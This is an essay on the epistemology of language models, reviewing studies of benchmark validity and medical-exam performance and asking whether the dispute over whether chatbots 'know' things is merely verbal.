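Hilary Kornblith begins with animals and argues that knowledge is a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it. In *Cognitive Epistemology*, Stephens (2024) defends a similar view and uses Kornblith's comparison with gold. Someone who thinks all yellow, rock-like lumps are gold will pick out many real pieces, but she will also pick out pyrite and may miss a nugget that isn't yellow. To find out what gold is, we have to examine the metal and not just people's idea of it.

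Kornblith relies on cognitive ethology, the study of how animals think in their natural surroundings. Ethologists explain behaviour partly by what animals know. For example, a plover that pretends to have a broken wing must keep track of the fox to lead it away from the nest. Animals survive partly because they have capacities that reliably give them true beliefs about their environment, and for Kornblith such beliefs are knowledge. On this view, people are one species of knower among many, and making them the standard would be as odd as defining digestion by the human stomach. Paul's taxonomy is similarly broad, running from roundworms to chatbots.

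Whether a chatbot belongs to Kornblith's kind depends on what unifies the kind. If it is reliably produced true belief, a chatbot could belong, provided that it has beliefs. If it is the contribution to survival, a chatbot probably doesn't belong, since being right about Canberra doesn't help it survive. Stephens's account is closer to the second view, because it describes knowledge as internal structures that benefit survival. The comparison with gold doesn't settle the matter, since a chatbot could be like an odd-coloured nugget, which is still gold, or like pyrite, which only looks like gold.

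It is also less clear that knowledge has a hidden nature. Chemists discovered that all gold has the same atomic number, which explains most of gold's properties. Nobody has found anything comparable for knowledge. Stephens adds evidence from cognitive psychology and evolutionary theory to Kornblith's evidence from ethology, and these sciences may describe different things.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

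Ernest Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge, so he can set a high standard for one of them without denying that animals know things. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, if one gust blows it off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot apt when it hits because of the archer's skill. Similarly, a belief is apt when it is true because of the believer's competence, and Sosa calls this animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt, so the knower has to be right about her own reliability, and not by luck.

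Despite its name, animal knowledge includes much of what people know. A woman who remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and has never wondered how good her memory for capitals is, has animal knowledge of that fact. A chatbot might have animal knowledge too, if it has beliefs and a real competence with capitals. For reflective knowledge, it would also need to assess its own answers competently. Writing "I'm quite sure" doesn't show that it can, because a model can also write that after a false answer.

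Hila makes a similar distinction but reserves the word "knowledge" for the higher, reflective grade. If we apply that rule to people, they know much less than they seem to. Few people remember where they learned the capital of Australia, let alone whether they checked the source. A critic who requires reflection of machines but not of people is holding machines to a higher standard than humans.

### Performance, competence and valid tests

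In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished performance, what someone does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that cognitive scientists often define competence as internal knowledge. That definition would settle the question about machines in advance. They propose instead that competence is a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions.

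A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal checks of construct validity to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. Designers check human tests on people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a language model such a test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

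Comparing two groups fairly requires what statisticians call measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the answers, ξ is the ability or trait being tested, y is a particular level of it, and g is a group. The equation means that among people at the same level, the spread of answers doesn't depend on which group they belong to. If girls and boys with equal mathematical ability do differently on a question about cricket scores, the question is partly testing knowledge of cricket. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should check this before they compare models with people. For example, a personality questionnaire might ask people to rate "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" from 1 to 5, with the second rating reversed in scoring. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 and 2, which averages 3 and looks like an ordinary human personality.

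An exam works only if a person who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly can answer the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) argues that this holds for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and also write bad haikus. Examiners can therefore choose questions that only a person who understands the concept will get right. The same questions are a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

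Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even when they had a definition right, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example, and the same share of those that asked them to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an alternating rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to write one. When the models had to judge whether something was an example, about 27% of their answers were wrong, compared with 50% for guessing (a failure rate of 0.55, where 1 is chance).

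The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the comparison may overstate how well people apply the concepts they can define. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. Mancoridis and colleagues exclude single facts, such as the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth, because a fact is not a rule to apply to new cases. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against a model's understanding than against its knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

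### One examination, two passes

If a student and a model each score 95% on a medical licensing examination, what can we infer from each pass? The model's score is realistic, since *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's licensing examination.

| Inference from the pass | Student | Model |
|---|---|---|
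| It would score about as well on more questions of the same kind | Yes | Yes, if it had not memorised the questions |
| It could answer without a list of options | Usually, though less well | Only a further test can show this |
| Its right answers rest on sound reasons | Usually | Only a further test can show this |
| It is ready to treat patients | Partly, together with its clinical training | No |

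Past exam papers are often online, so models may have memorised some of the answers. But memorisation doesn't fully explain their scores. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no detectable difference in accuracy between published questions and new ones written by experts.

The answer options can also help a model choose correctly. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, shown only the four options without the question, chose the right one 35.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. In medical ethics, it could often rule out an option such as withholding information from a patient. A student could do the same, but examiners don't expect this to account for much of a 95% score.

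In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 questions with "None of the other answers", which became the new correct option. Models could then no longer succeed by recognizing the original answer in the list.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
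| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

Bedi and colleagues think a system that reasoned through the questions would have done equally well on both versions. That standard is too strict, because recognising the right treatment in a list is easier than ruling out every other treatment, and students would probably lose marks too. No students took the altered test, so we don't know how much of the drop in scores is specific to models. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the fewest marks.

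A larger study has a similar problem. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 77.3% to 47.0% when the researchers changed the form of the questions. Some altered questions required the model to pick out every true statement. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% when choosing one of five options. Some of the lost marks may therefore have come from lucky guesses or from ruling out wrong options.

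Wrong answers can also mislead. Lasik and colleagues found that a medical model, Meditron3-70B, averaged 16.8%, worse than guessing, when the instructions included a sample answer. It averaged 55.8% on the same examinations when they simplified the instructions and restricted the form of its reply. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, at first marked "the entire limb" wrong because the answer key had an underscore between the words, a difference that a human examiner would have ignored.

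*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) had four fairly small models justify their answers to a Spanish medical examination. Depending on the model, between 13% and 38% of the correct answers came with a wrong reason. On most accounts of justification, a model that picks the right drug for a bad reason doesn't know that the drug is right.

So the student's pass supports more conclusions than the model's, although the scores are equal, because examiners already know more about students. The two passes are closer in strength as evidence about a single fact. Each is decent evidence that the candidate can pick out the standard treatment for a common disease, and asking a few reworded questions would make the evidence better.

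### A comparison that included people

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. People saw the grids as pictures, while models received them as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour. OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles and people solved 73%.

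The solvers also wrote down their rules. In one puzzle, a person wrote the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

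The gap is probably real, but these figures make it look more certain than it is, because Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules behind about another 19% of people's correct answers. In the unlikely case that all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. If the unclassified rules were like the classified ones, it would be about 9%. People might also have used the colour numbers if they had seen them.

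Models did far worse with pictures. Only 29.2% of o3's answers were right, yet it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It had often found the rule and failed to apply it. Its score therefore understated its competence with pictures, though it had overstated it in the other format. Newer models have replaced all three that Beger and colleagues tested, but the method works for any model that can state its rule.

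### Two opposite biases

Anthropomorphism is the habit of crediting things with human qualities on too little evidence. Fluent text encourages it because, until recently, only people could write a good paragraph about Australian politics, and anyone who could do that could also do much else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, includes a warning by Goddu and colleagues that crediting AI with even part of human knowledge is "misguided and downright dangerous". They fear that people will misjudge the technology's limits. The overview also describes van Rooij and Guest's argument that AI systems are decoys, which tempt psychologists to mistake success on a task for human-like thought.

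*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the primatologist Frans de Waal named the opposite error anthropodenial. Anthropodenial means dismissing a capacity because an animal or machine doesn't show it in a recognisably human way. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of this bias in research on language models.

Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something unrelated to that competence may have caused it. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

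This defence can be abused, because if a model's supporters can blame any failure on an unrelated factor, no result will count against them. They should have to name the factor, remove it and show that the model then succeeds, as Lampinen did.

The other form is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model which succeeds by a different method from ours isn't really competent. A network might add numbers by an unfamiliar procedure that works for any numbers. Millière and Rathkopf would count that network as competent at addition, but not one that had memorised a table of sums. They judge competence by how general the method is. By that test, marking Gemini down for sorting shapes by their colour numbers isn't chauvinism, because its rule failed on the next grid.

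They also advise against including physical make-up in the definition of a capacity. If knowledge required a living body by definition, no experiment could show that a chatbot knew anything. But some kinds, such as gold, are defined by what they are made of. Someone who thinks knowledge requires a living body could say that knowledge is one of these kinds, though she would still have to explain what life adds.

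Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a related mistake, comparing machines with an idealised picture of people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a network while excusing people's slips as performance errors. Giving people and machines the same test under similar conditions avoids this mistake. On one set of German medical questions, students averaged 35% and three chatbots scored 93–96%, according to *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*. If the chatbots' few errors were enough to show that they know no medicine, we would have to conclude that the students know none either.

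### A benchmark that isn't modelled on people

Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human capacities, but only as a template for the search, which researchers may revise in light of what they find. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests that researchers begin by keeping the role a concept plays in a theory and dropping whatever presupposes human experience. Conscientiousness in a model, for example, can't mean effortful self-discipline. The paper also suggests writing new questions in several parallel versions.

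For knowledge, this would mean testing how widely a model can use a piece of information. If it has the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital, it should give the same answer across many wordings and formats, notice the error in a text that calls Sydney the capital, and send a traveller to the right city for an embassy. It should keep its answer when a user merely insists that it is wrong, but change it when shown good evidence that the government has moved. Researchers could also check whether the model uses the same internal representation each time. The result would be a profile, for each fact or subject, of where the model can and can't use the information.

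A single average can hide such a profile. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If one model got 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right, and another got 70% and 90%, the first would score 84% on the two subjects combined and the second 73%. If the subjects counted equally, the first would score 70% and the second 80%. There is no reason to treat law as nearly six times as important to knowledge as chemistry. Researchers could instead compare the thousands of models now available to find which kinds of question the same models tend to get right, as psychologists have long done with people, and build tests around those patterns.

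People would still decide which patterns count as "knowledge", guided by a word they learned from human cases. But such a benchmark would not require a model to succeed or fail as people do, and people could take it too. They would probably give more consistent answers than many models when a question was reworded, but do much worse at naming the capitals of two hundred countries.

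## Is the disagreement merely verbal?

Suppose researchers had found out everything a chatbot can and can't do with the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Two people could accept all the results and still disagree about whether the chatbot knows the fact. They would seem to be disagreeing only about the word "know". A dispute is merely verbal if it arises wholly because the parties mean different things by some word. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, points out that the right response to such a dispute is to declare it over. So it matters whether Yildirim and Paul, who think language models have a kind of knowledge, are in a merely verbal dispute with Goddu and colleagues, who think the models have none.

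### The man and the squirrel

The standard example of a merely verbal dispute comes from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A man walks quickly around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being to the squirrel's north, then to its east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel is always facing him through the trunk. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so they have nothing left to argue about once they have distinguished the two meanings.

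Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a definition, which he treats as a first approximation. A dispute about a sentence S is verbal when:

1. the parties disagree about what some expression in S means; and
2. the dispute about S arises wholly because of that disagreement.

In James's example, S is "The man goes round the squirrel" and the expression is "goes round". The word "wholly" matters because many disputes are partly verbal. Suppose two people disagree about whether knowing a capital takes a belief or just the right answer, and also about whether a chatbot would still say "Canberra" if someone reworded the question. Agreeing on a meaning for "know" would settle only the first disagreement.

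Whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal depends on what the parties already agree about. Two people who agree that the man went round some animal, but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, have a factual dispute over the same sentence, "The man went round the squirrel." Similarly, a dispute over "The chatbot knows the capital" could be verbal between one pair of people and factual between another.

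Agreement can also be merely verbal, as when people accept the same sentence about a chatbot but hold very different views of it. An engineer may say that a chatbot knows a country's capital and mean only that its weights contain the information. Cappelen and Dever may say the same thing and mean that the chatbot has a mind.

### Banning the word

James could resolve the squirrel dispute by giving two definitions, but people often can't define the words they use. Chalmers quotes the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that a whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. The narrator and the biologist Linnaeus need not disagree about whales, even if neither could say exactly what "fish" means.

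Chalmers therefore proposes the method of elimination, a test that doesn't depend on definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one and is not itself verbal. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. Otherwise it was, unless the language has no other words for what they disagree about.

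Suppose two neighbours argue about whether a third is a thief, and then try to continue without the words "thief" or "steal". They may still disagree about whether she took a bicycle from a shed, which is a question about what happened. But if they agree that she took it without asking and meant to return it the next day, they were probably arguing about the word.

Some of the remaining disagreements are about how to use the banned word, even though they can be stated without it. Astronomers who agreed about Pluto's size and orbit could still disagree about whether scientific terms should follow tradition. An answer might settle whether Pluto is a planet, but only by determining how to use the word "planet". Chalmers doesn't count such disagreements as part of the original dispute.

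When people give rival answers to a question of the form "What is X?", they can replace X with a separate numbered word for each answer. Chalmers applies this to justification. A belief is justified-1 if it rests on evidence available to the believer, and justified-2 if it comes from a method that tends to produce true beliefs. An internalist and an externalist may agree that justified-1 beliefs are associated with having reasons and justified-2 beliefs with getting things right. If they also agree about everything else, their dispute about what justification is was very likely verbal.

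The same treatment helps with the clairvoyant Norman. His belief that the President is in New York is justified-2 but not justified-1, and reliabilists and their critics can both accept this. They may still disagree about whether Norman ought to hold the belief, and that disagreement would not be merely verbal.

We could say that a system knows-1 a fact if it is disposed to give the right answer, as part of a general pattern of giving right answers on many subjects. It knows-2 the fact if it also has goals of its own and uses the fact to pursue them. We can then ask whether the two sides disagree about which systems know-1 and which know-2.

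### What is the dispute about?

Jenkins (2014), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, offers a rival account that emphasises what a dispute is about. On her definition, quoted by Miller (2022) in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, two parties have a merely verbal dispute if and only if they are sincerely engaged in what looks like a dispute, they don't disagree about its subject matter, and they appear to disagree about it only because they use some piece of language differently. The squirrel dispute fits this definition as well as Chalmers's, assuming it is about how the man and the squirrel moved.

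The accounts can classify a dispute differently when people care about the word itself. Suppose two newspaper editors agree about how much a reviewer enjoyed a film, but argue about whether it "literally" blew his mind. Their dispute is verbal by Chalmers's definition because it arises wholly from a disagreement about what "literally" means. For Jenkins, it is not merely verbal if its subject matter is the correct use of "literally", because the editors do disagree about that. Miller also treats disputes of this kind as verbal but not merely verbal. Chalmers could accept this, since he mentions that one might reserve "merely verbal" for cases in which nobody is concerned with the word itself. He also thinks some words are worth arguing about, since whether people call an act "torture", for instance, can change how they treat it.

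Miller objects that Jenkins's account requires us to identify the subject matter but doesn't explain how. In Miller's example, two conversations about American elections are going on at one pub table. During a lull, everyone hears Aidan say that Bernie Sanders won "the election" with 79.6% of the vote. Evan, at the other end of the table, replies that it was 69.8%. Aidan means the Alaskan primary and Evan the Hawaiian one, and each would accept the other's figure if they realised this. We can tell that they aren't really disagreeing only because we have been told what each is talking about.

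The arguments about chatbots are harder to classify this way because they could be about language models or about knowledge itself. The two sides may agree about most of what the models do and how they do it, but they plainly disagree about what knowledge is. We don't have to decide in advance which subject is at issue, since the method of elimination lets us ban the word "know" and see which disagreements remain.

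### A chatbot that passes every test

Computer scientists argue about "understand" much as philosophers argue about "know". In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) think that the opponents mean different things by the word, and differ mainly over whether understanding requires consciousness.

They imagine a chatbot called Z. Anyone can inspect its code, weights and training data, and it only performs mathematical operations on its input. It excels on every existing test of language processing and will excel on any future test. But it seems to have no subjective experience. It is the chatbot equivalent of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but feels nothing.

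Goldstein and Stanovsky ask whether Z understands, and offer a definition of understanding for each answer. Those who say yes mean functional understanding, which a model has if it performs a task at least as well as a human expert. Those who say no mean conscious understanding, which also requires the model to be conscious. Goldstein and Stanovsky don't claim that either definition is the correct one. They think the two lead to different research programmes, one that builds harder and harder tests and another that looks for signs of consciousness.

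Their evidence for the split comes from well-known writings. The philosopher Michael Dummett held that a robot that behaved like a speaker in the essential respects would have as good a claim as a person to implicit knowledge of what words mean, however different its inner workings. Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Alan Turing quoted in 1950, said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. John Searle imagined someone who speaks no Chinese using a rulebook to produce sensible replies in Chinese, and later said the example was partly about consciousness.

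These quotations show that some people tie understanding to consciousness and others don't, but they don't show that this difference explains the current dispute. Goldstein and Stanovsky also quote a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender and colleagues say that human speakers have intentions, share common ground and model one another's mental states. Someone could think understanding requires all of this without having a view about consciousness. Goddu and colleagues, for example, argue in their letter that language models lack knowledge because they are not agents, and consciousness plays no part in the argument.

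Goldstein and Stanovsky consider the objection that whether Z understands depends on how it works inside. They answer that Z can't be a giant table of stored replies, because there are infinitely many meaningful texts and Z's hardware is finite. It also can't rely on misleading patterns in its training data, because it would then fail some test. This rules out two bad ways of passing tests, but the remaining ways may not all be equally good. A person who thinks understanding requires a world model could still want to check whether Z has one.

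The functional definition also sets an odd standard. It implies that a chess program that beats every human understands chess, and that a pocket calculator understands long division. Goldstein and Stanovsky accept the first result, and point out that researchers stopped using chess as a benchmark for understanding once programs outplayed people. They take this as a sign that researchers treat such success as understanding and move on to something harder. But researchers may equally have concluded that chess was never a good test of understanding.

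The dispute about Z looks verbal. The people who disagree all accept that Z passes every test and, for the sake of the story, that it feels nothing, so if we ban the word "understand", they may have nothing left to disagree about. Real chatbots are different, because people disagree about how well they would do. Bender and Koller predicted that a sensitive enough test would expose any system that had learned only from text. Those who expect such systems to pass disagree with them about a matter of fact. The story leaves out this disagreement by assuming that Z always passes. Some people also think that nothing could do what Z does without consciousness, because consciousness has a function in understanding. Their disagreement with Dummett isn't merely verbal either.

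### The dispute without the word "know"

To apply the method to the dispute between Yildirim and Paul and their critics, we have to ban "know" and "knowledge", along with near-synonyms such as "understand" and "grasp". Without these words, Goddu and colleagues can't state the title of their letter, *LLMs don't know anything*, and Yildirim and Paul can't say that models have instrumental knowledge, but each side can still say a good deal.

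Goddu and colleagues agree with Yildirim and Paul about more than their papers' titles suggest. Goddu and colleagues call language models impressive, and allow that the way a model links tokens can reflect the truth about a subject such as physics or arithmetic. They add that its answers are true and relevant only "by our lights", meaning that it is people who judge them so. Yildirim and Paul could accept that.

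The two sides don't disagree about robustness either, meaning whether a model's answers stay right when someone rewords the question. Yildirim and Paul themselves reported that GPT-4 changed its answer when they replaced a ball and a box with a sphere and a cube. Goddu and colleagues think that guessing what comes next is not enough "no matter how robust" it is, so a model that passed every rewording test would not change their minds. Robustness does matter to reliabilists, and researchers can measure it.

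"Goals of its own" covers two claims. The first is that a language model has needs, as an animal does, and pursues goals because of them. Yildirim and Paul don't say this in their article, and their definitions don't require it. The second is that a model acts at all. Paul later says that it acts by generating language, while Goddu and colleagues say that it does nothing. Both sides could watch the same model write the same paragraph and still disagree, so closer observation is unlikely to settle whether it acts.

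The disagreement about causes also has two parts. The first, which researchers can test, is whether a system that has learned only by prediction can work out what would happen if someone intervened in an unfamiliar situation. Goddu and colleagues contrast prediction with knowledge that supports intervention, so they seem committed to expecting such a system to fail. The second is whether the system could have the idea of making something happen. If Goddu and colleagues would deny that it has this idea even if it answered every question about interventions correctly, no test of its answers could prove them wrong on this point.

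A final question is whether a model's internal states preserve the structure of the things it writes about. Yildirim and Paul expect that they do to a limited extent, whereas Goddu and colleagues describe models as linking "empty tokens". If "empty" means that nothing in the network corresponds to the structure of the world, researchers can test the claim by decoding and editing the network's activations. If it means that the tokens would have no significance for the model whatever its internal structure, the dispute is about what significance is.

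| Claim, without "know" | Yildirim and Paul | Goddu and colleagues | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models often give true and relevant answers | Yes | Yes, by human standards | Agreed |
| Their answers always stay right when someone rewords the question | No | They don't claim this, and it would not change their view | Agreed |
| Language models have goals of their own that come from their needs | They don't claim this | No | Agreed, or at least not in dispute |
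| A language model acts when it writes | Yes, on Paul's later account | No | Disputed and conceptual |
| Its internal states preserve some of the structure of the things it writes about | Probably, to a limited extent | Apparently not | Disputed and testable |
| A system that learns only by prediction can work out the effects of new interventions | Possibly | Apparently not | Disputed and testable |
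| Such a system can have the idea of making something happen | Possibly | No | Disputed and conceptual, unless lacking the idea would lead to particular errors |

Using the numbered words similarly leaves the two sides little to dispute about whether a chatbot knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A chatbot that reliably answers questions about capitals, among many other things, knows-1 this fact. Goddu and colleagues can accept that, since they don't deny that the answers are good. The chatbot doesn't know-2 the fact, because it has no goals of its own, and nothing in the 2023 article implies that it does know-2 it.

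But Yildirim and Paul were also interested in what they call worldly knowledge. We can say that a system knows-3 a fact if it uses a world model to work out what the fact is about. Yildirim and Paul think that training on prediction might take a system from knowing-1 to knowing-3, and Goddu and colleagues think this is absurd. They still disagree when "know" is replaced with these numbered terms.

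### Do they contradict each other anyway?

One might object that both sides write in English and presumably mean by "know" what other English speakers mean by it. If the word has a single public meaning, then "Language models know some things" and "Language models don't know anything" contradict each other, and the dispute seems not to be merely verbal.

Chalmers answers with another version of the squirrel story. Suppose that everyone in the argument intends to use "go round" as the wider community does, and that the community uses it only in the compass sense. Then those who deny that the man goes round the squirrel are wrong, but their mistake is about English, and they could correct it without learning anything new about the man or the squirrel. Chalmers counts this dispute as verbal even though the parties contradict each other.

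If a good survey found that English speakers apply "know" to anything that answers reliably, the title of Goddu and colleagues' letter would probably be false. They would have learned something about the word but nothing new about language models. If the survey found that speakers apply "know" only to living things, Yildirim and Paul could give up the phrase "instrumental knowledge" and keep their hypothesis about world models.

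Jonathan Schaffer and Timothy Williamson pressed Chalmers on whether it is still worth getting right whether a thing really is X, once we have settled which numbered versions of X it satisfies. Chalmers replies that the remaining question matters only if we care about the word. That seems right for "go round", but it is less obvious for "knowledge" if Hilary Kornblith is right that knowledge is a natural kind. People who argued about whether pyrite was gold were not just arguing about English, but they could have stated their disagreement without the word "gold", by asking whether pyrite had the same composition as the metal in their coins. Similarly, anyone who thinks that animals' knowledge has a hidden nature can describe that nature and ask whether chatbots share it. Chalmers suggests that Kornblith would do better to say that he cares about a certain explanatory role, not about what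 knowledge "really is".

There is a better reason to doubt that the dispute is wholly verbal. On Chalmers's definition, a dispute is verbal only if the disagreement about the word explains the disagreement about the case, and he admits that the explanation might sometimes go the other way. Goddu and colleagues think that human learning depends on taking part in the world as living, social beings. This is presumably why they use "know" as they do, since they did not start with an unusual definition and then apply it to chatbots.

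As a rough check for such cases, Chalmers suggests asking whether the parties would still disagree about the sentence if they agreed about the word. Here the answer depends on which meaning they agree on. If they all used "know" for knowing-1, they could all say that the chatbot knows the capital. If they all used it for knowing-2, they could all say that it doesn't, at least for current models. Either agreement would end the dispute about Canberra. But if they adopted Paul's later view that knowledge is information that guides action, Goddu and colleagues would still deny that the chatbot knows anything, because they deny that it acts, and the dispute would become one about action.

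### Does the standard for knowing shift?

A woman doing a quiz with friends might say a chatbot knows the capital of Australia. If she were about to post her passport to an embassy there, she might say it doesn't really know, and look up the address on an official site. Some epistemologists, called contextualists, think both remarks could be true, because the context affects how good a position one must be in to count as "knowing".

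If contextualism is right, people who seem to disagree about whether a chatbot knows something may just be applying different standards. Similarly, one person can say that a man is tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another can deny it, meaning tall for a basketball player. Chalmers counts such disputes as verbal, so contextualism, where it applies, would make the disagreement about chatbots more verbal.

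Chalmers also thinks that contextualism settles less than it seems to. Suppose a contextualist says "know" sometimes refers to knowledge-low, which people often have, and sometimes to knowledge-high, which they never have. A sceptic says it always refers to knowledge-high, so nobody knows anything, and someone else says it always refers to knowledge-low, so people know plenty. All three could agree about who has which kind of knowledge, in which case they differ only about what "know" refers to. Their disagreement would be more than verbal if they also disagreed about, say, which kind a person needs before she acts on what she has been told.

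Contextualism may explain some of the disagreement in the survey by Fierro and colleagues, in which computer scientists were more willing than philosophers to say that language models have knowledge. If respondents applied their own field's usual standard for knowledge, many of their answers don't conflict. But the survey didn't vary the context, so this is a guess.

A shifting standard for knowledge explains much less about Goddu and colleagues' position. The standard that rises when someone is about to post her passport concerns how strong one's evidence is, or how many ways of being wrong one can rule out. Goddu and colleagues think a language model is like a map, which doesn't know the way home however careful its surveyor was. For them, the model isn't excluded because its evidence is too weak, so lowering the standard would not make it a knower.

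### Are the replacement words any clearer?

The table replaces "know" with words such as "act", "goal" and "structure", but people argue about these too, so the method may only have moved the problem to other words. Chalmers expects this and recommends repeating the procedure until the parties reach words they use in the same way.

The critics say that language models are not agents, but "agent" could mean two things. An agent-1 can learn to select outputs that bring it closer to a goal over several steps. An agent-2 can do this too, and also pursues goals that come from its own needs as a living thing. Many systems built on language models are arguably agents-1, and no current one is an agent-2. Both sides could accept this and disagree only about which kind deserves the word "agent". Their disagreement would be more than verbal if they thought that being an agent-2 made some further difference,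 for instance to how well a system could learn about causes.

The result is different for "represent". We can say that an internal state represents-1 a board position if researchers can read the position from it and if editing the state changes the network's moves as changing the board would. By that test, Othello-GPT represents-1 the board, and experiments can test whether a chatbot represents-1 the objects in a story. Some critics will answer that these states represent things only to the researchers and mean nothing to the network. If asked what would make a state mean something to the network, they might say that the network must use it, and the editing experiments already bear on that. Or they might say that the network must be conscious of what it represents.

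At that point the method may not help any further. Suppose two people agree about everything a mouse does and everything in its brain, but disagree about whether it is conscious. If they can't use "conscious", they can say only that there is, or isn't, something it is like to be a mouse, which is the same disagreement in other words. Chalmers thinks they have reached bedrock, a real disagreement that no simpler terms can clarify. His other examples are disputes about what people morally ought to do and about what exists. Daniel Dennett disagrees about consciousness. He thinks that once we have settled what a system can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty.

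The lack of a definition isn't enough to make "know" bedrock as well, because most words lack one. Someone might claim that it is bedrock because attempts to analyse knowledge have failed since Gettier, and Williamson holds that knowledge is basic. But nobody has an exact definition of "car" either, and if two people agreed about a vehicle's wheels, engine, purpose and legal status, it would be strange to think they could deeply disagree about whether it was a car.

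We can apply the same test to the chatbot. Suppose two people agree about how often it is right, what its internal states are like, whether it is conscious, whether it has goals and how far anyone ought to trust it, but disagree about whether it knows the capital of Australia. It is hard to see what is left for either to be right about. So "know" is probably not bedrock, though some of what people mean by it may be. Chalmers notes that some disputes about justification come down to what people ought to believe. If knowing requires justification, we may eventually have to ask whether "ought to believe" applies to a chatbot at all, and that question may be as hard to restate as the one about the mouse.

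### How much of the dispute is verbal?

Merely verbal disputes usually end once the parties see that they are using a word differently. In Knoll's example, people appear to disagree because they use "billion" for different numbers, and a single question would clear up the confusion. On Miller's account, a dispute is merely verbal only if each party already accepts what the other is saying but doesn't realise it.

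Goddu and colleagues had read Yildirim and Paul's definition of instrumental knowledge. They pointed out that psychologists use the term for something else, then disagreed about prediction and causes. This is good evidence that the dispute is not just a misunderstanding. It isn't conclusive, because people sometimes keep arguing about a word even when they know the dispute is only verbal, if they care what others will infer from the word.

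The disagreement about simple facts is mostly verbal. Both sides accept that a chatbot can correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital and that it has no needs of its own. The 2023 article credits a model with instrumental knowledge, but by this it means little more than that the model gives correct answers. Neither side has named anything the chatbot would do differently depending on whether it "knows" the capital.

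The disagreement about causes and structure is not merely verbal, because experiments can show that one side is wrong, whatever anyone means by "know". Yildirim and Paul think a network trained to predict text could come to represent how things in the world affect one another, and their critics think it couldn't. The main obstacle to settling it is that Goddu and colleagues don't say which questions about interventions a system would have to answer to change their minds.

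The dispute about agency is partly verbal. If agency means only selecting outputs that serve a goal, or only acting on one's own needs, the two sides agree about current systems. But their disagreement is substantive if the critics are right that a creature must act on its own behalf to learn what causation is, which is a claim about how learning works and could be false.

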